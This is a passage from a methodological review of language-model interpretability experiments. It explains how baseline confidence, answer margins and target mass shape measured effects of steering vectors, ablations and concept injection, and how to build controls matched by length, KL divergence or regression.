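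A push of d logits raises the target's probability most when the target starts d/2 logits below even odds, because it then ends d/2 logits above even odds, crossing the steepest part of the sigmoid. The best starting probability is 0.27 for a push of 2 logits and 0.12 for a push of 4, and it is close to 0.5 only for very weak pushes. Choosing the prompts on which a model is most uncertain therefore doesn't guarantee the largest effect.

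### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) separate the baseline's influence from other reasons an intervention might succeed or fail. They measure how much an intervention raises the target mass, which in their experiments is the total probability of the tokens associated with a concept.

The derivation starts from the earlier small-change formula, in which logit changes δᵢ with weighted average δ̄ raise the probability of token i by about pᵢ(δᵢ − δ̄). Let rᵢ be 1 for target tokens and 0 for all others. Adding up the rises over the target tokens gives the covariance between r and δ, with each token weighted by its baseline probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

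change in target mass ≈ SD(δ) × SD(r) × Corr(r, δ)

Shafran and Geva call the first factor capacity. It measures how far the intervention moves the logits relative to one another, and for small changes, KL is approximately half its square. The third factor, alignment, is positive if the logits of target tokens tend to rise relative to the rest and negative if they tend to fall.

The second factor is responsiveness, which depends only on the baseline. Because r contains only zeros and ones, its standard deviation is

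√(m(1 − m))

where m is the target mass. Responsiveness is 0.5 when m is 0.5, about 0.1 when m is 0.01 or 0.99, and 0.01 when m is 0.0001. It peaks at intermediate target mass because improbable tokens need a large rise in their logits to gain much probability, while tokens that already have most of the probability have little left to gain.

Capacity also depends on the baseline. In the yes/no case, raising the logit of "yes" by Δ gives a capacity of Δ√(p(1 − p)), a responsiveness of √(p(1 − p)) and an alignment of 1. Their product is p(1 − p)Δ, the rule for small pushes derived earlier. Capacity and responsiveness each contribute a factor of √(p(1 − p)), so a low capacity can mean either that the network passed on little of the intervention or that the model was already confident.

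Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with 50 concepts such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. They used GPT-4.1-mini to generate sentences that expressed each concept and neutral sentences that did not. The target tokens were those that appeared only in the sentences expressing the concept.

Capacity closely predicted the measured KL for random directions at a wide range of strengths. The output was sensitive mainly to a small set of directions, which varied with the context and were equivalent to 23 to 47 dimensions depending on the model, or about 1 per cent of the residual stream. Shafran and Geva also trained linear classifiers to detect each concept and used the classifiers' directions for steering. Restricting the classifiers to 128 high-capacity dimensions improved the median steering score by 17 to 118 per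 cent, depending on the model, and lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Both versions steered the same 16 prompts, so different baselines can't explain the improvement. Capacity therefore reflects the direction of an intervention as well as the model's confidence.

To test responsiveness, they ranked all tokens by baseline probability and recorded which ones gained probability under steering. At strengths that left the text reasonably fluent (a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 from a language model judge), the 2.5 per cent of tokens with the highest baseline probability received about 94.5 per cent of the total increase. Random directions gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the context restricts which tokens gain probability, regardless of the steering vector.

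The 94.5 per cent figure is less restrictive than it sounds. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the top 2.5 per cent contains about 6,400. On most text these tokens hold nearly all the probability, and random changes to the logits would also give them most of the increase. The result does show that fluent steering seldom makes a very improbable token likely, but a token can be among the 6,400 most probable and still have almost no chance of appearing.

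The main experiment used 16,000 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long. For each concept, Shafran and Geva added a steering vector at the last token or one of the seven before it, and measured the change in target mass at the last token. They then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the gain in target mass was 84 per cent smaller when only capacity was low and 95 per cent smaller when only responsiveness was low. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. When all three factors were low, the effect was close to zero.

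These comparisons leave out the middle half of the range, so differences between typical prompts should be smaller. The 95 per cent reduction is also measured in probability, so the group with low responsiveness would show a much smaller gain even if an intervention shifted the target tokens' logits equally in both groups. The experiment confirms that the small-change formula remains a useful guide for real steering vectors, but it does not show that the vectors had less influence on the network where responsiveness was low.

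Selecting prompts by their baselines can't equalise alignment. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most increase each concept's probability in each context. For most models, directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from another context had at most 40 per cent of the local direction's alignment. Two prompts with the same margin and target mass can therefore respond very differently to the same vector.

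### Did studies of unreliable steering account for the baseline?

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines why steering works on some tasks and fails on others. It tested Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour. Steering moved the logit difference away from the intended answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

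Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable on datasets where the activation differences between the two answers pointed in a consistent direction, and where the activations for the two answers were well separated along that direction. They also built vectors from seven prompt formats. The vectors for a given dataset often pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86) yet performed similarly, which suggests that reliability depends mainly on the dataset. Datasets also differ in baseline confidence, but they did not test whether it predicts reliability.

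The softmax can't explain the movements in the wrong direction, because the measurements are logit differences. Final normalisation might explain some of them. Suppose a vector adds 0.3 logits towards the intended answer but also enlarges the residual stream, so that normalisation shrinks every logit difference by 5 per cent. A question that starts with the intended answer 2 logits ahead rises to 2.19, but one that starts 8 ahead falls to 7.89. Any question that starts more than 5.7 logits ahead would count as a failure. A scatter plot of steered against unsteered logit differences would show this pattern.

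The related thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also uses a score that is less vulnerable to shrinkage. It averages the logit difference over all test questions at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fits a line to the averages, and uses the slope as the score. Adding or subtracting a vector at right angles to the activation enlarges the activation by the same amount, so the resulting shrinkage is the same at equal positive and negative strengths and does not affect the slope.

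Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference between the two answers' activations divided by the variation within each answer. It correlated with the slope score at 0.76, and at 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset. They did not measure baseline confidence, but controlling for the dataset partly accounts for it by removing differences in average confidence between datasets. Differences between models on the same dataset remain. They acknowledge that an unknown third variable could drive both separation and steerability.

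The baseline is a greater concern in Billa (2026), *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, because the measure of success is a change in probability. The predictor comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation to see which token ranks highest. In each of five models, the peak accuracy of this readout had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 families of two-answer prompts.

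The logit lens's accuracy is related to the baseline. In five broader families of prompts, the lens was right on 47 to 95 per cent of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on at most 17 per cent of those the model got wrong. In a family with a high score, the answer tokens may therefore already have substantial probability, which also makes their probability easier to raise. Comparing layers on the same prompts avoids this problem, since every layer shares the same output baseline. Billa found correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, and a pooled correlation of 0.51 after accounting for depth.

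One of Billa's exceptions shows why an average baseline can mislead. On prompts about gender, the logit lens was right half the time, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a baseline probability of about 0.4, "leaving little room for improvement", and recommends checking baseline probabilities. That is sound advice, but a baseline of 0.4 doesn't convincingly explain the small rise. From 0.4, an increase of 1 logit would raise the probability to 0.64, and a rise of 0.012 corresponds to an increase of only about 0.05 logits. Either the vector had little effect on the logits, or the 0.4 is an average over prompts with baselines near 0 and near 1, where a change in logits barely affects the probability. Plotting each prompt's baseline would distinguish these possibilities.

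Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied a baseline filter in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. They produced 1.4 million steered responses from three models, using 150 concepts and 50 prompts, and excluded any pair of prompt and concept for which the unsteered response already expressed the concept. This avoids attributing to steering what the model would have done anyway. But it removes only the pairs at one end of the range of baseline behaviour, and a pass-or-fail judgement on an unsteered response can't show how close the remaining pairs were to passing.

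The missing information could affect one of Fan and colleagues' main comparisons. Depending on the model and method, steering succeeded in 7 to 15 per cent of attempts for surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, and in 13 to 30 per cent for discourse features, such as asking a clarifying question. They suggest that steering vectors capture surface features less well. Another possible reason is that emojis and capitals have very low baseline probabilities in ordinary answers, so an equally good vector would need a larger effect to produce them.

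None of these four studies tested baseline confidence as an alternative explanation. Their geometric predictors may well be right, and the comparisons within datasets or between layers support them. It is unknown how much of the remaining variation in steering success comes from baseline confidence.

### Near-ties and flip rates

Research on edited text offers an analogy for how flip rates depend on the margin. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on French questions with accents and apostrophes removed or typing errors added. It divided the questions each model had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by margin, the difference in probability between the top two options. In all six models, answers in the group with the smallest margins changed from right to wrong most often. Overall accuracy fell by less than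 2 percentage points even under the heavier edits, so most of the instability was in a small part of the test set.

A text edit changes the information the model receives rather than directly changing its activations. It can affect every layer, and the size of its effect on the logits varies from question to question. Yu and colleagues also counted only changes from right to wrong. But with both text edits and activation interventions, flips should be more common at small margins because a smaller change in the logits is enough to reverse the order of the top two answers.

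A prompt set with many near-ties can make any intervention look powerful. Suppose a random vector, unrelated to the task, changes the logit difference between two answers. The change averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The vector will flip 42 per cent of prompts with a margin of 0.1, but only about 2 per cent of those with a margin of 1 and almost none with a margin of 2.

Near-ties are still useful if the metric is a logit difference. For flip rates, it makes sense to set aside prompts whose margin is within the model's numerical error and to report the other small-margin prompts separately.

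### What happens when only correct answers remain

Many experiments include only prompts that the model answers correctly, usually because a researcher can't study how a model computes a correct answer that it doesn't produce. But models are more often right when they are confident, so this filter removes a disproportionate number of low-margin prompts.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate for a well-calibrated model, meaning one that is right 70 per cent of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70 per cent. With two options, such a model is right on 62 per cent of prompts with a margin of 0.5 logits, 88 per cent with a margin of 2, and 99 per cent with a margin of 5. The table applies these rates to 1,000 prompts. The last column uses a stricter filter that requires four models to be right, assuming that they have the same margins and make independent errors.

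| Margin (logits) | Prompts in pool | Kept if one model is right | Kept if four models are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 124 | 30 |
| 2 | 300 | 264 | 181 |
| 5 | 500 | 497 | 487 |

Prompts with the smallest margin make up 20 per cent of the pool, 14 per cent after the first filter and 4 per cent after the second. Suppose an ablation changes the answer on 80 per cent of prompts with a margin of 0.5, on 30 per cent with a margin of 2 and on none with a margin of 5. The same ablation then has a flip rate of 25 per cent in the whole pool, 20 per cent after the first filter and 11 per cent after the second. In practice, the same questions tend to be difficult for different models, so requiring four correct answers would remove fewer low-margin prompts than this example suggests.

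Zur and colleagues instead kept only questions on which the model was undecided. Their baseline would be very different from that of a steering study restricted to correct answers, so comparing the two success rates would be a poor way to judge which steering vectors were better.

If an experiment needs correct answers, the researcher can still report how many prompts the filter removed at each margin. Also running the intervention on the excluded prompts and reporting those results separately would show whether the conclusion depends on the filter.

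### Measuring baselines and sampling prompts

A practical way to select prompts is to start with a pilot pool several times larger than the final set. The researcher runs the unmodified model once on each prompt and records the logits of the named answers, the margin between the top two tokens, and the target mass. These runs should use exactly the same wording and formatting as the final experiment. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, removing a few accents from a mathematics question changed the probability of the correct answer, and removing one more changed the model's answer.

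A scatter plot of margin against target mass then shows what kinds of baseline the pool contains.

| Target mass | Margin | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Small | Probability, KL and flips all respond readily to a push between the answers |
| High | Large | Weak pushes barely change probability or KL, and flips are rare |
| Low | Small | The top token may flip easily, but often between tokens unrelated to the question |
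| Low | Large | The model is confident of a continuation outside the named answers, which hardly register in probability |

When target mass is low, the margin usually describes tokens other than the named answers. A second plot should then show the signed logit difference between the named answers, because the effect of a push also depends on which answer it favours. If most prompts in the pool have low target mass, rewording them so that the answer comes next will usually help more than changing the metric.

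The next step is to divide the pool into strata, or bands of similar baselines, and sample equal numbers from each. This gives a usable estimate for every band, whereas a simple random sample may contain very few low-margin prompts. The cut-offs should reflect the expected effect size. Bands of 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and over 6 logits suit a push of about 3 logits, but every flip from a push of 0.3 logits would fall in the first band.

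Sampling the same number of prompts from each band, such as 50, changes the overall average, so the researcher has to weight each band's results by its share of the pool.

| Margin (logits) | Share of pool | Flips among 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 10% | 45 |
| 2–4 | 20% | 20 |
| 4–6 | 30% | 5 |
| Over 6 | 40% | 0 |

The answer flips on 70 of the 200 sampled prompts, or 35 per cent. Weighting each band by its share of the pool gives 20 per cent, which is the better estimate for the whole pool. The results for each band are more informative than either average, and other researchers can reweight them for a different mix of prompts. The band results also need error bars, because a band with no flips among 50 prompts could still have a true rate of up to 7 per cent.

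Bands stratified by baseline can still differ in other ways. Low-margin questions may concern more obscure facts or use different wording, so a difference between bands could come from content or wording rather than the margin. Balancing topics within each band helps. A stronger design keeps the question fixed and changes the baseline, as Bigelow and colleagues did by adding different numbers of example answers to the prompt. However, the added text may also change how the model processes the question.

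### Fixing positions in advance

The researcher chooses two token positions, one for the intervention and one for measuring the output. Baseline entropy is measured at the output position, so interventions at different earlier tokens in a prompt share a baseline if the output position stays the same.

In one example, Shafran and Geva used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They estimated how adding a vector for "green" at different tokens would affect the probability of "green" as the next word. The final token had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven tokens earlier, where the estimated effect was 3.2 times as large. Responsiveness was the same at each token because the output position did not change.

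The distance between the intervention and the measured token should also stay constant where possible. Shafran and Geva found that an intervention's KL fell in all four models as they measured it at later output tokens. A component that seems weaker on long prompts may just be farther from the measured token.

Searching for the most effective token positions is a sensible way to improve steering, but it can bias a comparison. If a researcher optimised the positions for one vector and used default positions for another, the first could appear better even if the two were equally good. In another experiment, Shafran and Geva used their formula to predict the effect of steering at each token, then steered only the quarter of tokens with the highest predictions. The steering score was better than with randomly chosen tokens in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44 per cent on average.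 Choosing the tokens with the lowest predictions made it 15.5 per cent worse.

A rule based on the prompt's structure avoids this, for example "intervene at the last token of the subject and measure the token after 'is in'". It also works for prompts of different lengths, where the tenth token might be part of a landmark's name in one and a preposition in another. If no position is obvious, the researcher can search for one on the pilot prompts, fix it, and then test the intervention on new prompts.

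For long reasoning, the experimenter must also choose where to measure, since the model may commit to an answer partway through. One option is to measure outcome distributions a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each unsteered solution, which takes far less compute than resampling at every token. Zur and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive method, training a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution from Llama's activations. On held-out tokens, the average KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions was 0.11 nats, compared with 0.19 for a probe trained on another model's activations for the same text and 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. However, training the probe still requires resampled outcomes, and success on held-out tokens doesn't establish that it would work on new questions.

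Positions from one solution share the same question and much of the same text, so researchers should calculate error bars by resampling whole prompts instead of individual tokens. Otherwise one solution with 200 measured positions would count as much as 200 separate questions.

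## Building controls and adjusting for the baseline

A researcher needs controls to claim that an intervention has a specific effect, and there are two main kinds. A control prompt receives the same intervention as the tested prompt but asks about something the intervention should not affect. If the answer to the control prompt shifts just as much, the intervention probably has a general effect on answers, such as a push towards "yes". A control intervention is a different intervention applied to the tested prompt, such as adding a random vector. If it has the same effect, the content of the tested vector probably doesn't matter.

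A control intervention on the same prompt has the same baseline as the tested intervention. A control prompt usually has a different baseline, so the researcher has to match the baselines or adjust for the difference.

### Matching control prompts

Studies of concept injection rely heavily on control prompts. The researcher adds a steering vector for a concept such as "oceans" and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the vectors could produce "yes" answers merely by biasing the model towards agreement or by lowering its confidence in any answer. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and the rate of "yes" answers did not increase.

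Answer rates can miss a general effect if the baselines differ. Suppose an injection adds 5 logits to "yes" on every question. A tested question that starts with a logit difference of −4 between "yes" and "no" rises to +1, so the answer flips to "yes". A factual question that starts at −12 only reaches −7, so the answer stays "no". The effect looks specific to the tested question, even though the injection added the same amount to both. *Introspection or confusion?* reports a similar pattern in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model, using the questions "Do you detect an injected thought?" and "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". The logit difference rose in much the same way on both questions as steering became stronger, but at an intermediate strength the model answered "yes" to the question about injection and "no" to the one about arithmetic.

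A control prompt should match the tested prompt in several ways:

- The sign and size of the logit difference, since both determine how a loss of confidence changes it.
- The target mass, because equal logit changes move the probabilities less when it is low.
- The answer format, including the instruction, the exact answer tokens and the distance between the intervention and the answer. Even a leading space matters, because " Yes" and "Yes" are different tokens.

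Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, grouped 34 control questions by baseline. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of the conversation, then measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". That probability changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with a clear answer, by up to 8.0 points on ambiguous questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?".

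The small changes on factual questions are weak evidence against a general effect. If "yes" starts at a probability of 0.0001, a push of 3 logits adds just under 0.2 percentage points. From even odds, the same push would add 45 points, so the ambiguous questions are much better evidence against a large general push towards "yes". They can't rule out a loss of confidence, though, because halving a logit difference of 0 leaves it at 0. The most useful controls would be unrelated questions with a baseline similar to that of the injection question, which was about 0.8 per cent in the condition with the largest effect.

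Researchers should measure these baselines, even for questions that seem to have an obvious answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) uses 20 questions chosen because the answer is "no". Before any steering, a Qwen model answered "yes" to two of them and a Llama model to one. Both wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether an ordinary household fire can destroy a diamond. The study also includes a third-person version of its question about injection, which keeps the topic and answer format almost the same. Researchers should still check the baseline of such a version, since a model may be more likely to say "yes" about another system than about itself.

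### Reversing the question

If the normal answer to every test and control question is "no", a push towards "yes" and a loss of confidence both raise the logit difference. Reversing the questions so that the normal answer is "yes" can separate the two effects. *Introspection or Entropy* reverses both the question about injection and the factual controls, with mixed results across 14 models. The table shows which way each explanation predicts the logit difference will move, with "up" meaning towards "yes".

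| Question | Normal answer | Push towards "yes" | Loss of confidence | Detection of the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a thought injected? | No | Up | Up | Up |
| Was this a control trial, with no injection? | Yes | Up | Down | Down |
| Is the Earth flat? | No | Up | Up | No change |
| Is the Earth round? | Yes | Up | Down | No change |

Reversing only the question about injection would not be enough, because for each version, detection and a loss of confidence predict the same result. The factual pair distinguishes these two explanations.

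A push and a loss of confidence can also occur together. If a question and its reverse start at equal distances on either side of zero, the average of their two changes is the push and half the difference between the changes is the shrinkage. Suppose an injection moves one from −8 to −3 and the other from +8 to +5. The changes are +5 and −3, so the push is 1 logit and the shrinkage is 4, or half of the original 8. Real pairs are rarely this symmetrical. A model may even answer "no" to both versions of a question, so reversing the wording doesn't always reverse the sign of the baseline.

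Reversal also works for behaviours other than saying "yes". In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested vectors intended to stop models from agreeing with users who are wrong. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user states a wrong answer and a mirrored prompt in which the user states the correct one. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four comparisons when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. Luo and colleagues suggest that the vectors made the models oppose the user in general.

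A loss of confidence could produce the same pattern if the models started out more confident of the correct answer when the user endorsed it. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it would help distinguish this explanation from opposition to the user. Subtraction should turn opposition into agreement, but a loss of confidence should remain if the vector is at right angles to the activation.

### Random vectors of equal size

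The most common control intervention is a random vector of the same length as the tested one. It checks whether any disturbance of that size at that site would have the same effect. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that this control is too weak, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions mostly misses the directions the network uses. The random vector therefore disturbs the output less than the tested vector does, which makes the tested vector look more distinctive than it is.

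The small-change formula for KL shows how large the mismatch can be. Luo and colleagues write it for an intervention cv, where v is a direction of length 1 and c is the strength:

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

The matrix F combines the Fisher matrix of the softmax with the sensitivity of each logit to the activation. If vᵀFv is nine times as large for the tested direction as for a random one, a random vector of equal length produces a ninth of the KL. A random vector therefore has to be three times as long as the tested one to produce the same KL.

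### Random vectors of equal divergence

Luo and colleagues matched their control vectors by KL divergence, measured over 16 tokens on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour. They adjusted the strength of every vector until its average KL was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, without using the behaviour scores. In Qwen3-14B, the tested vector moved the logit difference between the two answer choices by 4.23 on average, and they compared this vector with three sets of 320 control vectors.

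| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect (logits) | Vectors with a larger effect than the tested one | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the tested vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt from the same data with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The fully random vectors had an average effect of 1.12 logits, or 26.5 per cent of the tested vector's. This is surprising because a random vector is as likely to point away from an answer as towards it, so effects that reverse when the vector is reversed should average to zero. A loss of confidence doesn't reverse in this way, and could explain the positive average if the model initially preferred the wrong answer on most prompts. Matching by KL may add to this effect, since a random vector that has to be longer to match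 the KL also enlarges the residual stream more.

The vectors rebuilt with random signs are a stricter control. The tested vector is the average difference between activations on two kinds of example, and the control flips the sign of a random subset of those differences before averaging. This is meant to remove the concept while keeping everything else about how the vector was made. But the result often still points along the original direction or against it, and using more examples doesn't help, because the component along that direction and the total length shrink at the same rate. The tested vector narrowly failed the preset significance test against these controls, but the four that outperformed it were near-copies of it, each with a cosine of more than 0.80.

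*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared the same kinds of control across four models and seven behaviours. Across 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Raj drew 20 control vectors of each type for every combination. The tested vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the length-matched controls in 105 of the 109 cases, of the KL-matched controls in 92, and of the controls rebuilt with random signs in 79. Matching by KL was a harder test than matching by length, but the tested vector still passed it in most cases.

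All three control averages were close to zero in Raj's study. This is compatible with the 26.5 per cent found by Luo and colleagues, because Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour and counted movement in the intended direction as positive. A general push towards one answer would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, so it would largely cancel in the average.

### What matching on an outcome loses

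KL is an effect of the intervention, so matching interventions on it can remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. On a prompt where two answers have nearly all the probability, KL depends only on how their logit difference changes. Two vectors that push the same way and produce the same KL on that prompt must then have the same effect. To avoid forcing this result, researchers should match on separate prompts, as Luo and colleagues did. The match then depends on which prompts they choose, and two vectors that are equally disruptive on neutral text may not be equally disruptive on the tested questions.

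Matching can also fail. Ferrara tried to match random vectors to a target Jensen–Shannon divergence in two models. The vectors came within about 1 per cent of the target in Qwen2.5-7B (0.231 against 0.234) but overshot it by 40 per cent in Mistral-7B (0.080 against 0.057). Raj found a KL match for over 99 per cent of control vectors in three models, but for only 82 per cent in Mistral. If the failures are mostly vectors with unusual effects, leaving them out biases the comparison.

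Another mistake is to keep only the trials with similar divergence after running the experiment. Divergence can be low because the intervention was weak or because the model was already confident, so this filter also selects on the baseline. Ferrara recommends setting a range of intervention strengths in advance and modelling how the result changes as the divergence approaches zero.

If a vector has a larger effect than random vectors of the same length, it has more influence per unit of length, but this may only mean that it points along a sensitive direction. If its effect is also larger than theirs at equal KL, more of the change it causes in the output is in the behaviour being tested. It makes sense to report both comparisons, along with the length of each vector relative to the residual stream.

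### Size-matched controls for ablation

Ablations need control interventions too, because overwriting a component's output disturbs the network as well as removing information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) separates the two effects in image classifiers. Replacing a block's output with its average adds a vector to the residual stream. The control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, which preserves the length and location of the disturbance but removes its relation to the block's computation. A second version reverses the signs of about half the entries without moving any.

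The experiment covered every block, using 50,000 images and ten shuffles per block. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled control lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The average difference was −0.016 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.044 to +0.016, well within the 0.10 points chosen as negligible. The sign-reversed control gave a similar result. A researcher running an ordinary ablation study would have attributed this drop to the loss of what each block computes.

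The same test did find differences in two other classifiers. Real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their controls in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. But removing a block from those models also does more damage overall, about 2 points on average, and a block whose removal does 0.1 points of damage can hardly show a difference of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore divided the typical difference by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.20 for the smallest MambaVision model, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. On this scale, MambaVision no longer looks unusual compared with Swin-T.

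The result also depended on the metric. Real and shuffled ablations differed by up to about 0.1 nats in their effect on the log-probability of the correct class, but had almost the same effect on its rank among the 1,000 classes. Kousar and Zia conclude that the difference was in the model's confidence, not its evidence for one class over another.

Several details of the design carry over to language models:

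- One shuffle can mislead. For one Swin-T block, the estimated difference was 1.65 points with a single shuffle and 0.32 with ten.
- Shuffling can put large values where the network normally has small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled control cost 10.1 points and the real ablation only 1.4.
- Differences of opposite sign can cancel. Eight of Swin-T's twelve blocks differed significantly from their controls, but the average over all blocks was only 0.07 points.
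- Blocks may matter only as a group. Removing all the attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision model cost 20.6 points, against 7.8 for a control that used the same shuffle for every block in a stage.

### Strength controls for sparse autoencoders

Differences in size also complicate comparisons between two versions of the same intervention. A sparse autoencoder's code lists how strongly each feature is present in an activation. Different methods can produce different codes for the same activation, so patching the same group of features can add vectors of different size and direction. Zhang and colleagues examined whether such patches still have different effects when their strengths are equal.

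One experiment used pairs of sentences that call for "is" or "are", and patched features from one sentence into the other. The reference patch used the autoencoder's own code, and the alternative used coefficients refitted to the activation. The alternative was then rescaled to match the reference in total length or in KL. On 304 inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the two patches' effects on the logit difference differed by an average of 0.181 logits when matched by length and 0.021 when matched by KL. The reference patch changed the preferred verb on 175 inputs. The alternative did not change it on 11 of these when matched by length, but changed it on all of them when matched by KL.

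Matching KL is not always the best control. In a Gemma model, on 24 inputs that call for "himself" or "herself", the average difference was 0.085 logits after matching total length, 0.047 after matching KL, and 0.012 after matching length separately at each token. The two patches pointed in nearly the same direction but distributed their strength differently across the sentence, and a single scaling factor can't correct that mismatch.

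The agreement under KL is also partly built in, because Zhang and colleagues matched KL on the same inputs they used to measure the effect, which is why they describe the method as a diagnostic. Excluding the two answer words from the KL matching reduces the overlap, and the average difference on the Llama inputs was then 0.029 logits. A further test used patches built to differ from the reference. With a single scaling factor taken from other inputs, the average difference in the larger Gemma model fell only from 0.876 to 0.704 logits, and the difference grew on 216 of 346 inputs. This test is more realistic for a researcher who must fix the strength before seeing the results.

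### Regressing the result on the baseline

When no control prompt has quite the right baseline, a regression can adjust for the difference. The simplest version fits a line to the scatter plot of logit differences before and after the intervention:

after = a + b × before

As on the earlier plots, a slope b of 1 indicates a constant shift, and a slope between 0 and 1 indicates shrinkage. If the slope is 0, the original prompt no longer matters, and every answer ends up around the intercept a.

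To test for a specific effect, the researcher includes control prompts and adds a term for the type of prompt:

after = a + b × before + c × tested

The variable "tested" is 1 for a tested prompt and 0 for a control. The coefficient c estimates how much higher the final value is for a tested prompt than for a control prompt with the same baseline.

The following numbers are invented. They cover three test prompts about an injected thought and three control prompts about facts. Each value is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The control results are the same in both cases.

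| Prompt | Before | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Control 2 | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| Control 3 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Tested 1 | −14 | −7 | −5 |
| Tested 2 | −10 | −5 | −3 |
| Tested 3 | −6 | −3 | −1 |

In case A, the injection halves every logit difference. The tested prompts move towards "yes" by 5 logits on average and the controls by only 3, because the tested prompts started further from zero. The apparent specific effect is therefore 2 logits, but the regression gives a slope of 0.5 and a specific effect c of 0. In case B, the average change is 7 logits for the tested prompts and 3 for the controls, an apparent effect of 4 logits. The slope is again 0.5, but c is now 2, so half of the apparent effect remains after adjusting for the baseline.

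Direct matching gives the same answer. Control 1 and Tested 2 both start at −10. In case A both end at −5, while in case B Tested 2 ends 2 logits higher than Control 1. A study that counted only "yes" answers would find no effect in either case, because every logit difference stays below zero.

In general, subtracting the average change on control prompts from the average change on tested prompts gives

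c + (b − 1) × (average tested baseline − average control baseline)

The second term is zero only if the slope is 1 or the average baselines are equal. *Introspection or Entropy* and *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) both score injections by subtracting changes in logit difference this way. This method is better than comparing answer rates, but it doesn't fully correct for unequal baselines.

The regression assumes that both types of prompt have the same slope, and it is reliable only where their baselines overlap. If all the tested prompts started below −10 and all the controls above −4, the result would depend on extending the line into a range without controls, where logit caps or entropy neurons could make the relationship nonlinear. A clear value of c shows only that the tested prompts responded differently from the controls. Repeating the analysis with random vectors would show whether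 the difference depends on the injected concept.

### Why the change is always related to the baseline

*Introspection or Entropy* plots each question's average change against its baseline. The plot slopes downward, with the largest moves towards "yes" on questions where the model was most confident of "no". The article presents this as evidence that injection compresses logit differences towards zero.

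Some of this pattern is arithmetic. Subtracting the baseline from both sides of the first regression gives

change = a + (b − 1) × before

If b is the slope of entropy after the intervention plotted against baseline entropy, then the slope of the change in entropy against baseline is exactly b − 1, which is negative whenever b is below 1. A slope of 0.5 in the first plot and a slope of −0.5 in the second are therefore the same finding. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling, because the baseline appears on both axes of the change plot, once with a minus sign.

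Coupling can make the baseline look more informative than it is. Suppose the logit differences before and after an intervention are uncorrelated but vary equally widely. The change will still have a correlation of −0.71 with the baseline. A strong downward trend may mean only that the intervention has overwritten the prompt's influence. The downward slope in *Introspection or Entropy* is good evidence that b is below 1, provided the baselines are accurate. However, the after-on-before plot would show more clearly whether the questions kept their order and whether those about injection ended above the others.

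Noisy baselines cause a further problem, regression to the mean. Suppose the true baselines have a standard deviation of 2 logits, each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and the intervention does nothing. The expected after-on-before slope is then

2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

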